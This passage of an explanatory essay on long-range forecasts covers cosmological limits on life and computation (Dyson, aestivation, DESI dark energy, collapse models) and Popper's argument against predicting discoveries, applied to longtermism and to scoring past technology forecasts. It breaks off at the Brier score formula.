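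Soon after the accelerating expansion was discovered, Krauss and Starkman pointed out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that Dyson's plan fails if there is a cosmological constant. The acceleration surrounds every observer with a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. Quantum theory implies that such a horizon gives off very faint radiation at a constant temperature, now estimated at about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. Nobody has detected this radiation, which is far too weak to measure. If it exists, the universe has a minimum temperature, and a society can get colder only by running refrigerators, which use more energy than the cold saves. Each thought then requires some minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

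The store is finite because the horizon is only about 18 billion light years away. Krauss and Starkman calculated that within a little over two trillion years, light from anything outside our local supercluster will be stretched by a factor of more than 10⁵³. Even gamma rays will then have wavelengths longer than the distance across the horizon.

Krauss and Starkman argued that life must end in any universe that expands forever, with or without a cosmological constant. Matter thins out too fast for machines to gather more than a finite amount of energy. Hibernating life needs an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break while everyone who could repair it is asleep. And a finite brain has a finite number of states, so it must eventually either repeat itself or erase memories, which uses energy.

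In a talk reproduced in Edge's *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, Dyson answered the general argument. After two years of arguing by email, he thought both sides could be right because they were making different assumptions about life, which may last forever if it is analog but cannot if it is digital. His 1979 paper gives the angle between two stars as an example of an analog memory. In an expanding universe, people could measure the angle to more and more digits, though the number would grow only with the logarithm of time. This reply seems much less useful if there really is a cosmological constant, because the minimum temperature applies to analog creatures too.

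The 1998 discovery therefore changed the answer from an infinite time to a finite one, though the practical change is smaller than it sounds. Krauss and Starkman thought that the available energy could support creatures with metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years, and that proton decay might end life sooner. A claim that something can last forever is unusually easy to refute, because any process that sets a limit refutes it, however slow the process is. The 1998 discovery would have affected a claim about the next trillion years much less.

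### Would it pay to wait?

Even if the universe has a minimum temperature, it will eventually be much colder than it is now. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) proposed that advanced civilisations might already exist and be sleeping until the universe cools. They called this the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. It would explain why astronomers see no sign of them.

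The argument rests on Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. A bit of computer memory can be in two states, 0 or 1. Erasing it means putting it in the 0 state whichever it was in before, so two possibilities become one and the entropy of the memory falls by *k* ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total entropy to fall, so at least as much has to appear somewhere else. If it goes into surroundings at temperature *T* as heat, the energy needed is at least

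*E* = *kT* ln 2

Erasing one bit takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻²³ joules or so at 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of the cosmic background radiation left over from the Big Bang. Once the universe has cooled to the cosmological horizon's temperature of 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the minimum would be 10³⁰ times lower, so each joule could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits. Converting the Earth's mass into energy then would power more computation than converting the mass of the entire observable universe today.

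Computers can avoid most erasures by working reversibly, which means keeping their intermediate results and then running the calculation backwards to clear them. But they still have to correct errors, and when a correction replaces a wrong bit with a right one, the record of the mistake must be stored or erased.

The universe would take about 1.4 trillion years to reach its coldest era, and Sandberg and colleagues did not expect anyone to get the full benefit of waiting. Near the minimum temperature, a civilisation the size of a supercluster would need about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, most errors in stored data would come from quantum tunnelling, which further cooling does little to prevent, so they took about 10⁻⁸ kelvin as a more realistic working temperature. The universe should reach it in some 270 billion years, when the gain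 would be around 300 million-fold.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, accepted Landauer's principle but disputed the conclusions drawn from it. Landauer's formula gives the energy needed to move entropy into surroundings that are already in equilibrium, such as the background radiation. Most matter today is far from equilibrium. An engine running between a hot star and a cold asteroid, for example, can power a machine that moves entropy out of a computer's memory and into the asteroid.

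The number of bits that a civilisation can erase in this way depends only on how far its matter is from equilibrium:

*N* = (*S*max − *S*) / (*k* ln 2)

*S* is the present entropy of the matter and *S*max is the most it could hold. The background temperature does not appear in the formula, so a civilisation would gain nothing by waiting to erase its bits. Bennett and colleagues agreed that waiting becomes useful once a civilisation has brought all the matter it can reach into equilibrium. By then it would have taken over all that matter, and astronomers would almost certainly have noticed.

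This undermines aestivation as an explanation for the empty sky, but some of the gain from waiting remains as a bonus at the end. Bennett and colleagues also warned that their model of the background radiation was crude, and that a realistic one might remove even the bonus. In their reading, the aestivation argument leaves out places to put heat, an omission that could be noticed without new physics. Thomson made a somewhat similar mistake when he estimated the Sun's age, leaving out a source of heat that physicists had not yet discovered.

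### Is dark energy weakening?

All of the estimates of long waits assume that dark energy stays constant. In 2025 the collaboration that runs the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, reported evidence that it changes. DESI has measured how far the expansion of space has stretched the light of more than 30 million galaxies and quasars. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, and astronomers can use that distance as a ruler to trace how fast the universe expanded at different times.

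Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number *w*, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has *w* = −1 at all times. If *w* is above −1, dark energy thins out as space expands. The DESI team let *w* change with the size of the universe, *a*, which is 1 today:

*w* = *w*₀ + *w*ₐ(1 − *a*)

They combined their data with measurements of the cosmic background radiation and with one of three catalogues of exploding stars. With the catalogue from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project in Chile, they found *w*₀ = −0.752 ± 0.057 and *w*ₐ = −0.86, with an uncertainty of about 0.2. In this fit, dark energy was densest around four billion years ago, when it was about 13 percent denser than it is now, and its density has fallen since.

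Cahill (2025), in *A DESI universe with time-dependent dark energy is 119 Myr younger than a ΛCDM universe*, lists the evidence against constant dark energy as 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue. If dark energy were constant and the astronomers had judged their errors correctly, chance would produce a conflict of at least 2.8 sigma about once in 200 tries, and one of at least 4.2 sigma about once in 37,000. Physicists usually want 5 sigma, a probability of less than one in a million, before claiming a discovery.

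The gap between the catalogues suggested that some of the signal might come from the exploding stars and not from dark energy. Late in 2025 Brodie Popovic and colleagues on the Dark Energy Survey recalibrated their catalogue, which had given the strongest result. Its significance fell from 4.2 sigma to 3.2, a level that chance would produce about one time in 700 if dark energy were constant. This weakened the evidence against a constant but did not remove the conflict.

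Whether dark energy changes over time was still an open question in November 2026. Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reports that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey, a 20-year galaxy survey, "don't quite fit the leading theory of cosmology". That theory combines a cosmological constant with slow-moving dark matter, and a poor fit does not by itself show which part is wrong. Together, the measurements make changing dark energy a serious possibility, but one still too uncertain to assume in a forecast.

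Even if DESI's evidence that dark energy changes became firm, we could infer little from it about the distant future. Cahill calculated that if dark energy has changed as DESI's fits suggest, the universe is between 51 and 191 million years younger than it would be with constant dark energy. That is less than 1.5 percent of its 13.8-billion-year age. The predictions for the future differ much more. If the DESI formula continued to hold, dark energy would fall to about a quarter of its present density by the time the universe had doubled in size, and to about 4 percent when it had tripled, whereas constant dark energy would keep its present density. But the formula is a convenient curve that cosmologists fitted to the past, and no known law requires the future to follow it.

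Ngo (2026), in *Principle of no paradoxical Universe*, lists three futures that the DESI results allow. If dark energy recovers its strength, the expansion keeps accelerating. If it fades towards zero, the universe expands forever but ever more slowly. If it drops below zero, the universe stops expanding and collapses. In one simple model of the collapse, Ngo finds that the universe lasts about 35 billion years in total.

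### A universe that lasts 33 billion years

Luu, Qiu and Tye reached a similar figure in *The Lifespan of our Universe* (2025), using a model in which dark energy combines a cosmological constant with the energy of an axion field, a hypothetical field associated with extremely light particles. For most of the universe's history, the field was stuck, like a ball held on a slope by friction, and its energy behaved like a constant. As the expansion slowed, the friction weakened and the field began to roll downhill and lose energy.

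In the version that fits the data best, the field currently supplies 2.33 units of energy density and the constant supplies −1.61, where 1 unit is the universe's average energy density today. Together they give a dark energy total of 0.72, about what astronomers measure, and matter supplies the remaining 0.28. Today this dark energy accelerates the expansion much as a single positive constant would. The field will keep losing energy, while the negative constant stays the same. About 11 billion years from now, the total energy density reaches zero and the expansion stops. The universe then collapses faster than it grew and ends 33.3 billion years after the Big Bang, or roughly 20 billion years from now.

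At its largest, the universe is only 1.69 times its present size. The temperature of the background radiation is inversely proportional to size, so the lowest it ever gets is

2.7 K / 1.69 ≈ 1.6 K

By Landauer's formula, a civilisation that waited for this moment could erase 1.69 times as many bits per joule as it could today, instead of 10³⁰ times as many. Afterwards the background warms up again, and Dyson's analysis of a closed universe applies. He found that life in a collapsing universe could not speed up enough to fit infinite experience into the time left, even with an infinite supply of energy.

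The table compares this with the gains under constant dark energy. The proton-decay case uses a calculation by Sandberg and colleagues. If protons decay after about 10³³ years, a civilisation the size of a supercluster has to burn its fuel before then, and its waste heat keeps it much warmer than the universe around it.

| Assumption | Lowest working temperature | Erasures per joule, compared with today |
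|---|---|---|
| Constant dark energy and no other obstacle | 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K | 10³⁰ times |
| Constant dark energy; quantum tunnelling limits storage | 10⁻⁸ K | about 300 million times |
| Constant dark energy; protons decay after 10³³ years | 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | about 360,000 times |
| Collapse, in the best fit of Luu and colleagues | 1.6 K | 1.7 times |

Every row uses Landauer's formula, but the temperature that goes into it varies by nearly 30 powers of ten because it depends on what the universe will do over periods nobody has observed.

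The forecast of a collapse is also too uncertain to plan around. The lifespan of 33.3 billion years comes from the single best-fitting set of parameter values, and many other sets fit almost as well. Average values give a cosmological constant of −0.69 and a lifespan of 40.3 billion years, but the uncertainty on that constant extends up to zero, at which the universe never collapses. Luu and colleagues also had to analyse positive and negative constants separately, because simulations that allowed both got stuck near the ordinary positive value, where the data are compatible with having no axion field. They found that negative values fit better, but they used the 4.2-sigma result from before the recalibration weakened it.

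The collapse is therefore best read as a conditional forecast, like Dyson's. It follows if the field exists and has roughly these properties. In the best fit, the end comes 20 billion years from now, so even this model hardly affects claims about what people could do in the next few billion years, though it would rule out nearly everything physicists have written about the next trillion years.

### How far could anyone go?

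Dark energy also limits travel, because space expands while a traveller crosses it. Each light year covered later in the journey therefore counts for less on a map of where the galaxies are today. For something that leaves now and moves at the speed of light *c*, the total distance on that map is

*D* = ∫ *c* d*t* / *a*(*t*)

where *a*(*t*) is again the size of the universe compared with today. If dark energy is constant, *a* eventually grows exponentially and the sum approaches a limit. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), puts the limit at about 16.5 billion light years and calls the region inside it the affectable universe. Light has already reached us from galaxies that are now 46 billion light years away, so the affectable region is less than 5 percent of the volume we can see. Nothing that anyone does from now on can make a difference to the rest.

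If dark energy fades, *a* grows more slowly and the sum has no limit. Light could eventually reach any galaxy, and so could settlers if they kept launching new probes from the places they reached. In the long run, reaching a galaxy twice as far away would take eight times as long.

A collapse would not drastically shrink the reachable region. In the model of Luu and colleagues, *D* is between 14 and 15 billion light years, not far short of Ord's figure. A signal would have much less time to travel, but space would also stretch much less along the way. The destinations would be less useful, however, because a signal that covered the full distance would arrive just as the universe ended. It would have gone only about 8 billion light years by the time the expansion stopped.

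How much of the universe probes can reach depends more on their speed than on whether dark energy stays constant or the universe collapses. For a universe with constant dark energy, Sandberg and colleagues calculated that probes launched at 50 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion light years, and probes at 99 percent about 13 billion, which would give the faster probes access to 36 times as much matter. By comparison, the reachable volume in the collapsing universe is only about a third smaller than Ord's limit.

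How much a civilisation loses by delaying depends on the same unknown. *D* shrinks by one light year each year, so if dark energy is constant, a civilisation that waits loses about one part in five billion of the reachable volume per year. Some writers on the long-term future treat that as a reason to avoid needless delay, though a small one compared with the risk of a disaster along the way. If dark energy is fading to nothing, the loss isn't permanent, and a civilisation that set out a billion years late could still reach every galaxy on its map.

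## Can discoveries be forecast before they are made?

Dyson published his argument for endless life 19 years before astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. New knowledge upsets forecasts about people more often than forecasts about the cosmos, because it changes both what people can do and what they want. To describe life in a thousand years, a forecaster seems to need some idea of what people will have discovered by then. Karl Popper thought he could show by logic alone that nobody can predict such discoveries scientifically.

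### Popper's argument

Popper was briefly a Marxist as a teenager in Vienna. He later attacked what he called historicism, the belief that social scientists can predict history by finding the laws or trends behind it. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he claimed to have refuted historicism in five steps, which *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the book, sets out. In slightly different words, they are:

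1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects human history.
2. Rational or scientific methods cannot predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. They therefore cannot predict the course of history.
4. So no theory of history can do for historians what theoretical physics does for astronomers.
5. Historicists are therefore pursuing an aim that nobody can achieve.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the move from step 1 to step 3 with Thomas Malthus, who warned around 1800 that population growth would lead to mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the farming he knew and could not allow for what people would later learn about growing food and limiting births.

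Most of the dispute is about step 2. Popper's short defence was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later made the same point with a story in which a woman in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, she describes the rim, spokes and hub, and then realises that she has just invented it, so nobody will invent it in the future.

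Popper limited his conclusion in the same preface. He accepted that social scientists can make conditional forecasts, as economists do when they test a theory. He also wrote that his argument rules out forecasting history only "to the extent" that new knowledge may influence it. The argument therefore hardly counts against forecasting an outcome that new knowledge would hardly change, and logic can't settle how much difference new knowledge would make.

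### Can a machine predict its own results?

Popper admitted that his one-line defence of step 2 was not a proof. He gave the proof in *The Open Universe*, which he had written by 1962 but did not publish until 1982. He wanted to show that no predictor, human or mechanical, can use science to predict its own future results. He credited the technique to the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who had suggested it to him around 1950.

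Even a machine that knew every law of nature and never miscalculated could not predict a result of its own before first reaching it. Suppose the machine has a complete description of itself at noon and is asked to work out, by 12:30, a result it will first reach at 1:00. If it succeeds, it has reached the result by 12:30, so 1:00 is not the first time. If the calculation takes until 1:00, it has not predicted the result in advance.

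The machine might try to calculate only the marks it will print at one o'clock, without understanding them. But then it could print them at half past twelve, and anyone who could have used them at one o'clock could use them half an hour earlier. It might also try to simulate itself step by step. The simulation would have to cover everything the machine does before one o'clock, including the work of simulating, so it could never run ahead of the machine.

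Popper extended the result to groups. A society whose members share their findings is in effect one large predictor, so it cannot scientifically predict its own future knowledge either. An outsider could do better, but only by knowing everything relevant to the society's discoveries.

The proof applies only to complete and certain prediction. The machine could easily predict that it will print something at one o'clock, or that the answer will have no more than 1,000 digits if its display has only 1,000 places. The biologist John Maynard Smith reviewed *The Open Universe* in the *London Review of Books*, and the version of the claim he called reasonable was that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty".

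Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, were not convinced by Popper's earlier version of the proof, published in 1950. Two of its three arguments rely on the predictor having too little information about itself, and Rummens and Cuypers wanted a limit that would hold even for a predictor that had enough. The remaining argument uses a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel. Popper described a mathematical question that a computer cannot settle, and argued that the computer cannot predict whether it will be able to answer the question. Rummens and Cuypers reply that engineers could build a computer that responds to all such questions with an error message and could easily predict that it would do so.

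They prefer a simpler argument. A predictor has to announce a number *P*, either 0 or 1, before a second system chooses a number *A*. The prediction is correct if *P* = *A*. But the second system hears the announcement and always does the opposite, so *A* = not-*P*. A correct prediction would therefore require

*P* = not-*P*

and neither 0 nor 1 satisfies that. Even a simple circuit can defeat the predictor in this way. Takács, in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, imagines a superintelligent computer that must press a blue or a red button at 11:59 to predict which of two bulbs will light at noon. A sensor detects which button it presses and lights the other bulb. The computer knows exactly how the circuit works and still cannot press the right button.

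Rummens and Cuypers think the trouble arises because the prediction is itself a physical event that affects the outcome. An observer outside the universe, who had no effect on it, could predict the bulb correctly. Takács thinks the computer and the circuit become one system once the circuit reacts, so the computer is failing to predict itself. Syrakos (2024), in *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability*, concludes more modestly that nobody can predict something while also acting to prove the prediction wrong.

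If Syrakos is right, the paradox is not much of an obstacle to forecasting discoveries, since scientists do not usually respond to a forecast by doing the opposite. But forecasts can still change what people do. McDonough suggests that Marx helped to prevent the revolution he predicted, because capitalists could read his books and change their behavior. In his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, H. G. Wells drew on existing knowledge of radioactivity to imagine atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book and in 1933 thought of the nuclear chain reaction, so Wells may have made his forecast a little more likely to come true.

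### How much can anyone know about a discovery in advance?

MacIntyre's wheel is an extreme case, because someone who can describe a wheel knows most of what it takes to make one. Forecasters can often describe a discovery well enough to recognise it without being able to make it. For example, people in the early twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build a set.

Discoveries can sometimes be forecast quite exactly. In 1871 the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict several unknown elements. He expected one of them to have an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Chemists found it in 1886 and named it germanium, and its modern values are 72.6 and 5.3. The chemist William Crookes made a different sort of forecast in 1898, when he warned that the world would run short of wheat unless chemists learned to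 make fertiliser from the nitrogen in the air. Fritz Haber showed how to do it about a decade later.

| Discovery | What people could say beforehand | What they could not say |
|---|---|---|
| Germanium, found in 1886 | Its approximate weight, density and chemistry | Which minerals contained it |
| Fertiliser from air, a process shown in 1909 | What it would be made from and why people would want it | The catalyst, temperature and pressure that would work |
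| A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed in 1994 | The exact statement that the proof had to establish | The steps of the proof |
| Nuclear power, as seen from 1850 | Nothing specific, because nobody knew that atoms have nuclei | Everything about how it works |

Popper's argument applies fully to the right-hand column, because a complete statement of a new theory, or of a proof nobody has found, would be the discovery itself. The argument does not apply to the middle column, so somebody in 1900 could sensibly have asked whether chemists would make cheap fertiliser from air by 1920. It also allows a forecaster to predict that people will discover something important about energy in the next century, without saying what.

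Popper's defenders can reply that Mendeleev had already made the real discovery, the periodic pattern, and that finding germanium only confirmed it. That is a reasonable description of what happened, but if they say the same of every successful forecast, no example could count against step 2.

In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, a critic makes a related objection to Popper's logic. If "future knowledge" means things that people will know but nobody knows now, then by definition nobody knows any of it now, but the definition does not show that there will be any such knowledge. The critic compares Popper to a teacher who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because it is impossible to know the answer to a question whose answer you don't know. The teacher's reason is true of any exam, including one on which everybody gets full marks.

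The critic, like almost anybody, would nevertheless bet that unforeseen knowledge will influence history. But the objection weakens Popper's claim considerably. If step 2 rests on the past record of surprises, it has exceptions, and how much it restricts a forecast depends on the subject. The critic also points out that we may be able to predict some important developments even if we can't predict all of them.

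McDonough finds a different gap in Popper's argument, because step 2 covers only rational and scientific methods. McDonough therefore thinks the argument refutes Marx, who claimed to have a science of history, but not Oswald Spengler, who claimed an intuitive feeling for the destiny of civilisations. This gap doesn't help a forecaster much, because Popper's argument gives no reason to trust an intuitive feeling about the year one million.

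### Prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing and an admirer of Popper, uses "prediction" for a conclusion that follows from a good explanation and "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can yet know. In his strongest version of the distinction, quoted on the personal website noah's notes, he holds that no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome" of anything that new knowledge will significantly affect, whereas Popper's five steps do not mention probabilities.

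In an interview with Joe Walker in *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch said that somebody forecasting energy supplies in 1900 would have left out nuclear power. Even if told that nuclear power was coming, the forecaster might have wrongly concluded that people would burn much less coal and oil after 1950, and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the air. Nobody in 1900 could foresee an environmental movement that would turn many people against nuclear power. Knowing about one discovery in advance is therefore not enough to forecast its consequences, because later ideas affect how people use it.

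Even astronomical forecasts could fail, because people may one day be able to intervene, as Deutsch notes of the orbit of Mars. He adds that nobody can know for certain which parts of the future will be affected by new knowledge. But forecasters can still make reasonable judgments about this. For example, an astronomer can ignore human intervention in a forecast for 2090 but not in one for the year one million.

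Popper distinguished prediction from prophecy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought scientific predictions are typically conditional, and a scientist can make one unconditional by establishing that its condition holds. He thought long-range forecasts of this sort are possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system. Human society is none of these, so our ability to predict eclipses gives no reason to expect that we can predict revolutions.

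Popper's conditions are probably too strict. Astronomers can forecast roughly when the Sun will use up the hydrogen in its core, even though this will happen only once and the Sun is always changing. They can do this because they know the laws involved and little from outside affects the Sun. Isolation from human choices seems to matter more than recurrence. The infrared glow of a Dyson swarm is therefore a good forecast, because hardly anything its inhabitants might discover would prevent it.

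### Is forecasting AI like forecasting the climate?

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, partly because so many people could live in it. *A case against strong longtermism*, by the machine-learning researcher Vaden Masrani, uses Popper to argue that nobody can forecast the far future well enough to act on this view. Readers on the EA Forum were not persuaded, including Max Daniel of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where much of the early work on longtermism took place.

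Masrani summarised and answered Daniel's replies in a later essay, *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*. Daniel pointed out that climatologists make useful long-range forecasts, and asked why longtermists could not also make the conditional forecasts that Popper allowed. He thought Popper might be right about prediction in some technical sense, but that decision-makers need something weaker. He argued that if nobody could say anything about social or technological change, planning for climate change would be pointless too. He concluded that forecasting the arrival of dangerous AI is harder than forecasting the climate of 2100, but the same kind of problem.

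Masrani answered that climate forecasts rest on laws and AI forecasts only on trends. A law holds everywhere and always, so an astronomer can use the law of gravity to forecast that Halley's Comet will return in 2061. A trend is just something that has been happening, and it can stop. Popper had called the confusion of trends with laws "the central mistake of historicism". Masrani's examples of this mistake include predictions of mass famine in the 1970s, which assumed that population would keep growing exponentially while farming would not improve.

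The climate does not fit neatly on Masrani's side of this line. Physics relates the amount of carbon dioxide in the air to the warming it eventually causes, roughly as

Δ*T* = *S* × log₂(*C* / *C*₀)

Here *C* is the concentration of carbon dioxide, *C*₀ is the concentration before industrialisation, and *S* is the warming from each doubling. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated *S* at about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. If *S* is 3 °C, raising the concentration to 50% above its pre-industrial level eventually causes about 1.8 °C of warming, and tripling it causes about 4.8 °C.

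That is a conditional forecast based largely on physical law. To forecast the actual temperature in 2100, a climatologist also has to know how much carbon dioxide people will emit, which depends on politics and on inventions such as cheaper solar panels. Popper's argument applies to that part as it does to AI. Daniel noted that climate forecasts for 2100 would be of little use if a hostile AI killed everyone in 2050. Masrani accepts part of this. He treats the basic greenhouse effect as secure but is sceptical of detailed forecasts many decades ahead, citing a 2008 survey in which only 19 percent of climate scientists thought models did a good job of projecting sea levels fifty years away.

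Daniel is therefore right that forecasts of both climate and AI involve unpredictable human choices. Masrani is right that climatologists have something AI forecasters lack, because physics relates carbon dioxide to warming, but no known law relates the world's computing power to what AI will be able to do. Researchers have found regular curves linking the computing used to train a model to how well it predicts text, but they did so by fitting past results.

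Daniel's own example of a useful conditional forecast was that if Moore's law continued, a computer as powerful as a human brain would cost a certain amount by a certain year. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Despite its name, it is a trend, so the forecast is only as reliable as the assumption that the trend will continue. Popper objected to people who treat such trends as unstoppable, a mistake Daniel avoids by making the forecast conditional.

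Moore's law is also a problem for Popper. The engineer Gordon Moore published the first version in 1965, and chipmakers roughly kept up the doubling for decades, though at a slower pace than he first expected. To do so, they had to invent manufacturing methods that nobody knew in 1965. Moore had in effect forecast some results of future knowledge without knowing what that knowledge would be.

Masrani also criticises some estimates that are not extrapolated trends. One is a table in which two longtermist philosophers estimate the number of future lives. In one row, 10²⁵ people live in the Milky Way per century for 10¹¹ centuries, which gives 10³⁶ lives. Masrani calls this "false linearity", the mistake of extending a trend forever. But the figure of 10²⁵ people doesn't come from extending today's population growth. It describes a scenario in which people have settled the galaxy, and should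 be judged by how probable that scenario is.

Masrani also accuses longtermists of repeating the moral error that Popper saw in Marxism. If a better world is certain to come, people may feel justified in sacrificing others to bring it about sooner. This is a serious warning about how people use forecasts, but it would not make a forecast false. The comparison is also imperfect, because many longtermists work to prevent human extinction, which they would have little reason to do if they thought a good future was inevitable. One of the Toby Ord passages that Masrani quotes is also conditional, beginning with "if".

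In a 2021 essay, Masrani gave "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" as an example of a completely nonsensical prediction. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. AI has advanced so much since then that the prediction no longer looks nonsensical, whether or not it turns out to be true.

### Fermat's Last Theorem and a bet on fusion

Another critic of longtermism has argued that nobody can even estimate how likely a discovery is, citing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but it contained a gap he could not at first repair. On the morning of 19 September 1994, close to giving up, he took one last look at why his method had failed and suddenly saw how to fix it.

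The critic infers that if anybody could have estimated the chance of success that morning, it was Wiles, and he was badly wrong. We can calculate the odds in Russian roulette because we know how many chambers a revolver has. With a discovery, we don't know what is missing until we find it, so we can't tell whether it is an hour or a century away.

A single success is poor evidence for this. Suppose 100 mathematicians are about to abandon a problem, and a forecaster gives each a 2 percent chance of solving it that day. If the forecaster is right, about two will succeed and have stories like Wiles's, and nobody will tell stories about the rest. As one commenter noted, Wiles was also deciding whether to continue, not trying to give an accurate probability. He did continue, so he can't have thought the attempt was hopeless.

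Another commenter tried to show with a bet that the critic must have some opinion about future discoveries. The critic could bet either for or against a commercially viable fusion power plant operating by 2030, and would receive about 100 times the stake for being right. If *p* is the probability of such a plant, a stake of 1 unit returns on average

100*p* for a bet on the plant

100(1 − *p*) for a bet against it

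These are equal only if *p* is exactly one half, so anybody who prefers one side is acting on a belief about which outcome is more likely. The critic was willing to bet and admitted to leaning one way, but said this feeling was not evidence about the unknown discoveries fusion would require.

Both of them have a point. The bet shows that the critic has a credence, however rough, about a discovery that nobody has made, but not that the credence is reliable. A gambler with a strong feeling about the next spin of a fair roulette wheel would also prefer one side of a bet, even though the feeling would not help predict the result.

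### What is left when forecasts are probabilities?

Popper was right that we cannot predict the content of an unknown theory, even probabilistically, because nobody can give a theory a 30 percent chance without first stating it.

Popper's proof does not rule out forecasting that a discovery people can already describe will happen by a certain date. Rejecting such forecasts requires Deutsch's stronger claim that even the probabilities are unknowable. That claim seems too strong as a general rule. Life insurers do not know what will kill each customer, but they can see how often similar people have died. Similarly, a forecaster can look at how long similar mathematical conjectures have stayed open, or how often engineers have met their deadlines. If roughly one in five of the discoveries that a forecaster rates at 20 percent happens, and the forecaster's other probabilities match outcomes equally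 well, then those probabilities are informative. Deutsch's claim is much more plausible where there are no similar cases to count.

Masrani's more technical objection to using probabilities was that there are infinitely many possible futures and no natural way to divide the probability among them. A commenter replied that the same reasoning would prevent anyone from estimating how many guests will come to a Christmas party, which could also go in infinitely many ways. A host ignores nearly everything about the evening except the number of guests. A longtermist can likewise ask how many people will be alive at some date without having a probability for every detail of the world. The commenter accepted that this does not show that anyone can estimate the number well.

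Discoveries that nobody has thought of are harder to allow for. Nobody in 1850 had thought of nuclear power, so nobody had judged how likely it was. People could still have given some probability to the discovery of a new and much larger source of energy. Thomson's caveat about the Sun allowed for such a source, although he did not say how likely he thought it was.

Popper's argument therefore allows a forecaster to say that there is a 70 percent chance our descendants will build a Dyson swarm. People already have the concept, so the forecast does not require anyone to describe an unknown theory. But future discoveries could make the swarm much easier to build, or could provide a better source of power that makes it unnecessary. The forecaster would have to allow for both possibilities without knowing what the discoveries are, and has no record of earlier civilisations at this stage from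 which to calculate the 70 percent.

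## How accurate have long-range forecasts been?

People have long made forecasts about the coming decades, and many of the dates they named have now passed. Arguments about how accurate they were usually rest on anecdotes, with optimists citing forecasts that look prescient and sceptics citing embarrassing ones. A fair test would score every forecast a person or method produced, including the dull ones.

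### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for tests of this kind and concluded that it is hard to learn much from the record of old forecasts. Many are too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, experts surveyed by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, expected "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. That could mean one vaccine against everything, which nobody has, or widely used vaccines against common diseases, which people already had in 1964. A 1980 forecast of a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000 is much easier to judge. The actual population was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was a few percent too high.

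A precisely worded forecast can still be hard to check. Another forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Checking it requires deciding where each city ends, and the sources that Muehlhauser's contractors found had no figures for 2000 itself.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each a 50 percent chance, but far too confident if they gave each 90 percent. Words are a poor substitute for numbers because people can interpret them differently. In 1961 the US military chiefs told President Kennedy that a planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of three to one against.

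Even when forecasts are clearly worded and include probabilities, an accuracy score means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Anyone can correctly predict that the world's population will still be above five billion in ten years. A good test compares forecasters with a baseline, such as a simple extension of the existing trend or a poll of educated people taken at the time, but such baselines seldom exist for old forecasts. It is also unclear how hard the forecasters tried to be accurate, because as far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody who wrote or funded even the best-known studies ever went back to check them.

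### Forty-five out of a hundred

*The Year 2000*, a well-known 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts in various scientific fields rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45 percent received an average rating of at least "okay", which he counted as accurate. The experts were most impressed by the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and of computers throughout business, and least impressed by those of human hibernation and of the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

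Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. A second list in their book supports this reading. They described its 25 "less likely" possibilities as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means a probability between 17 and 83 percent. Anything on the first list should therefore have had a probability above 83 percent.

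The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score,

(*f* − *x*)²

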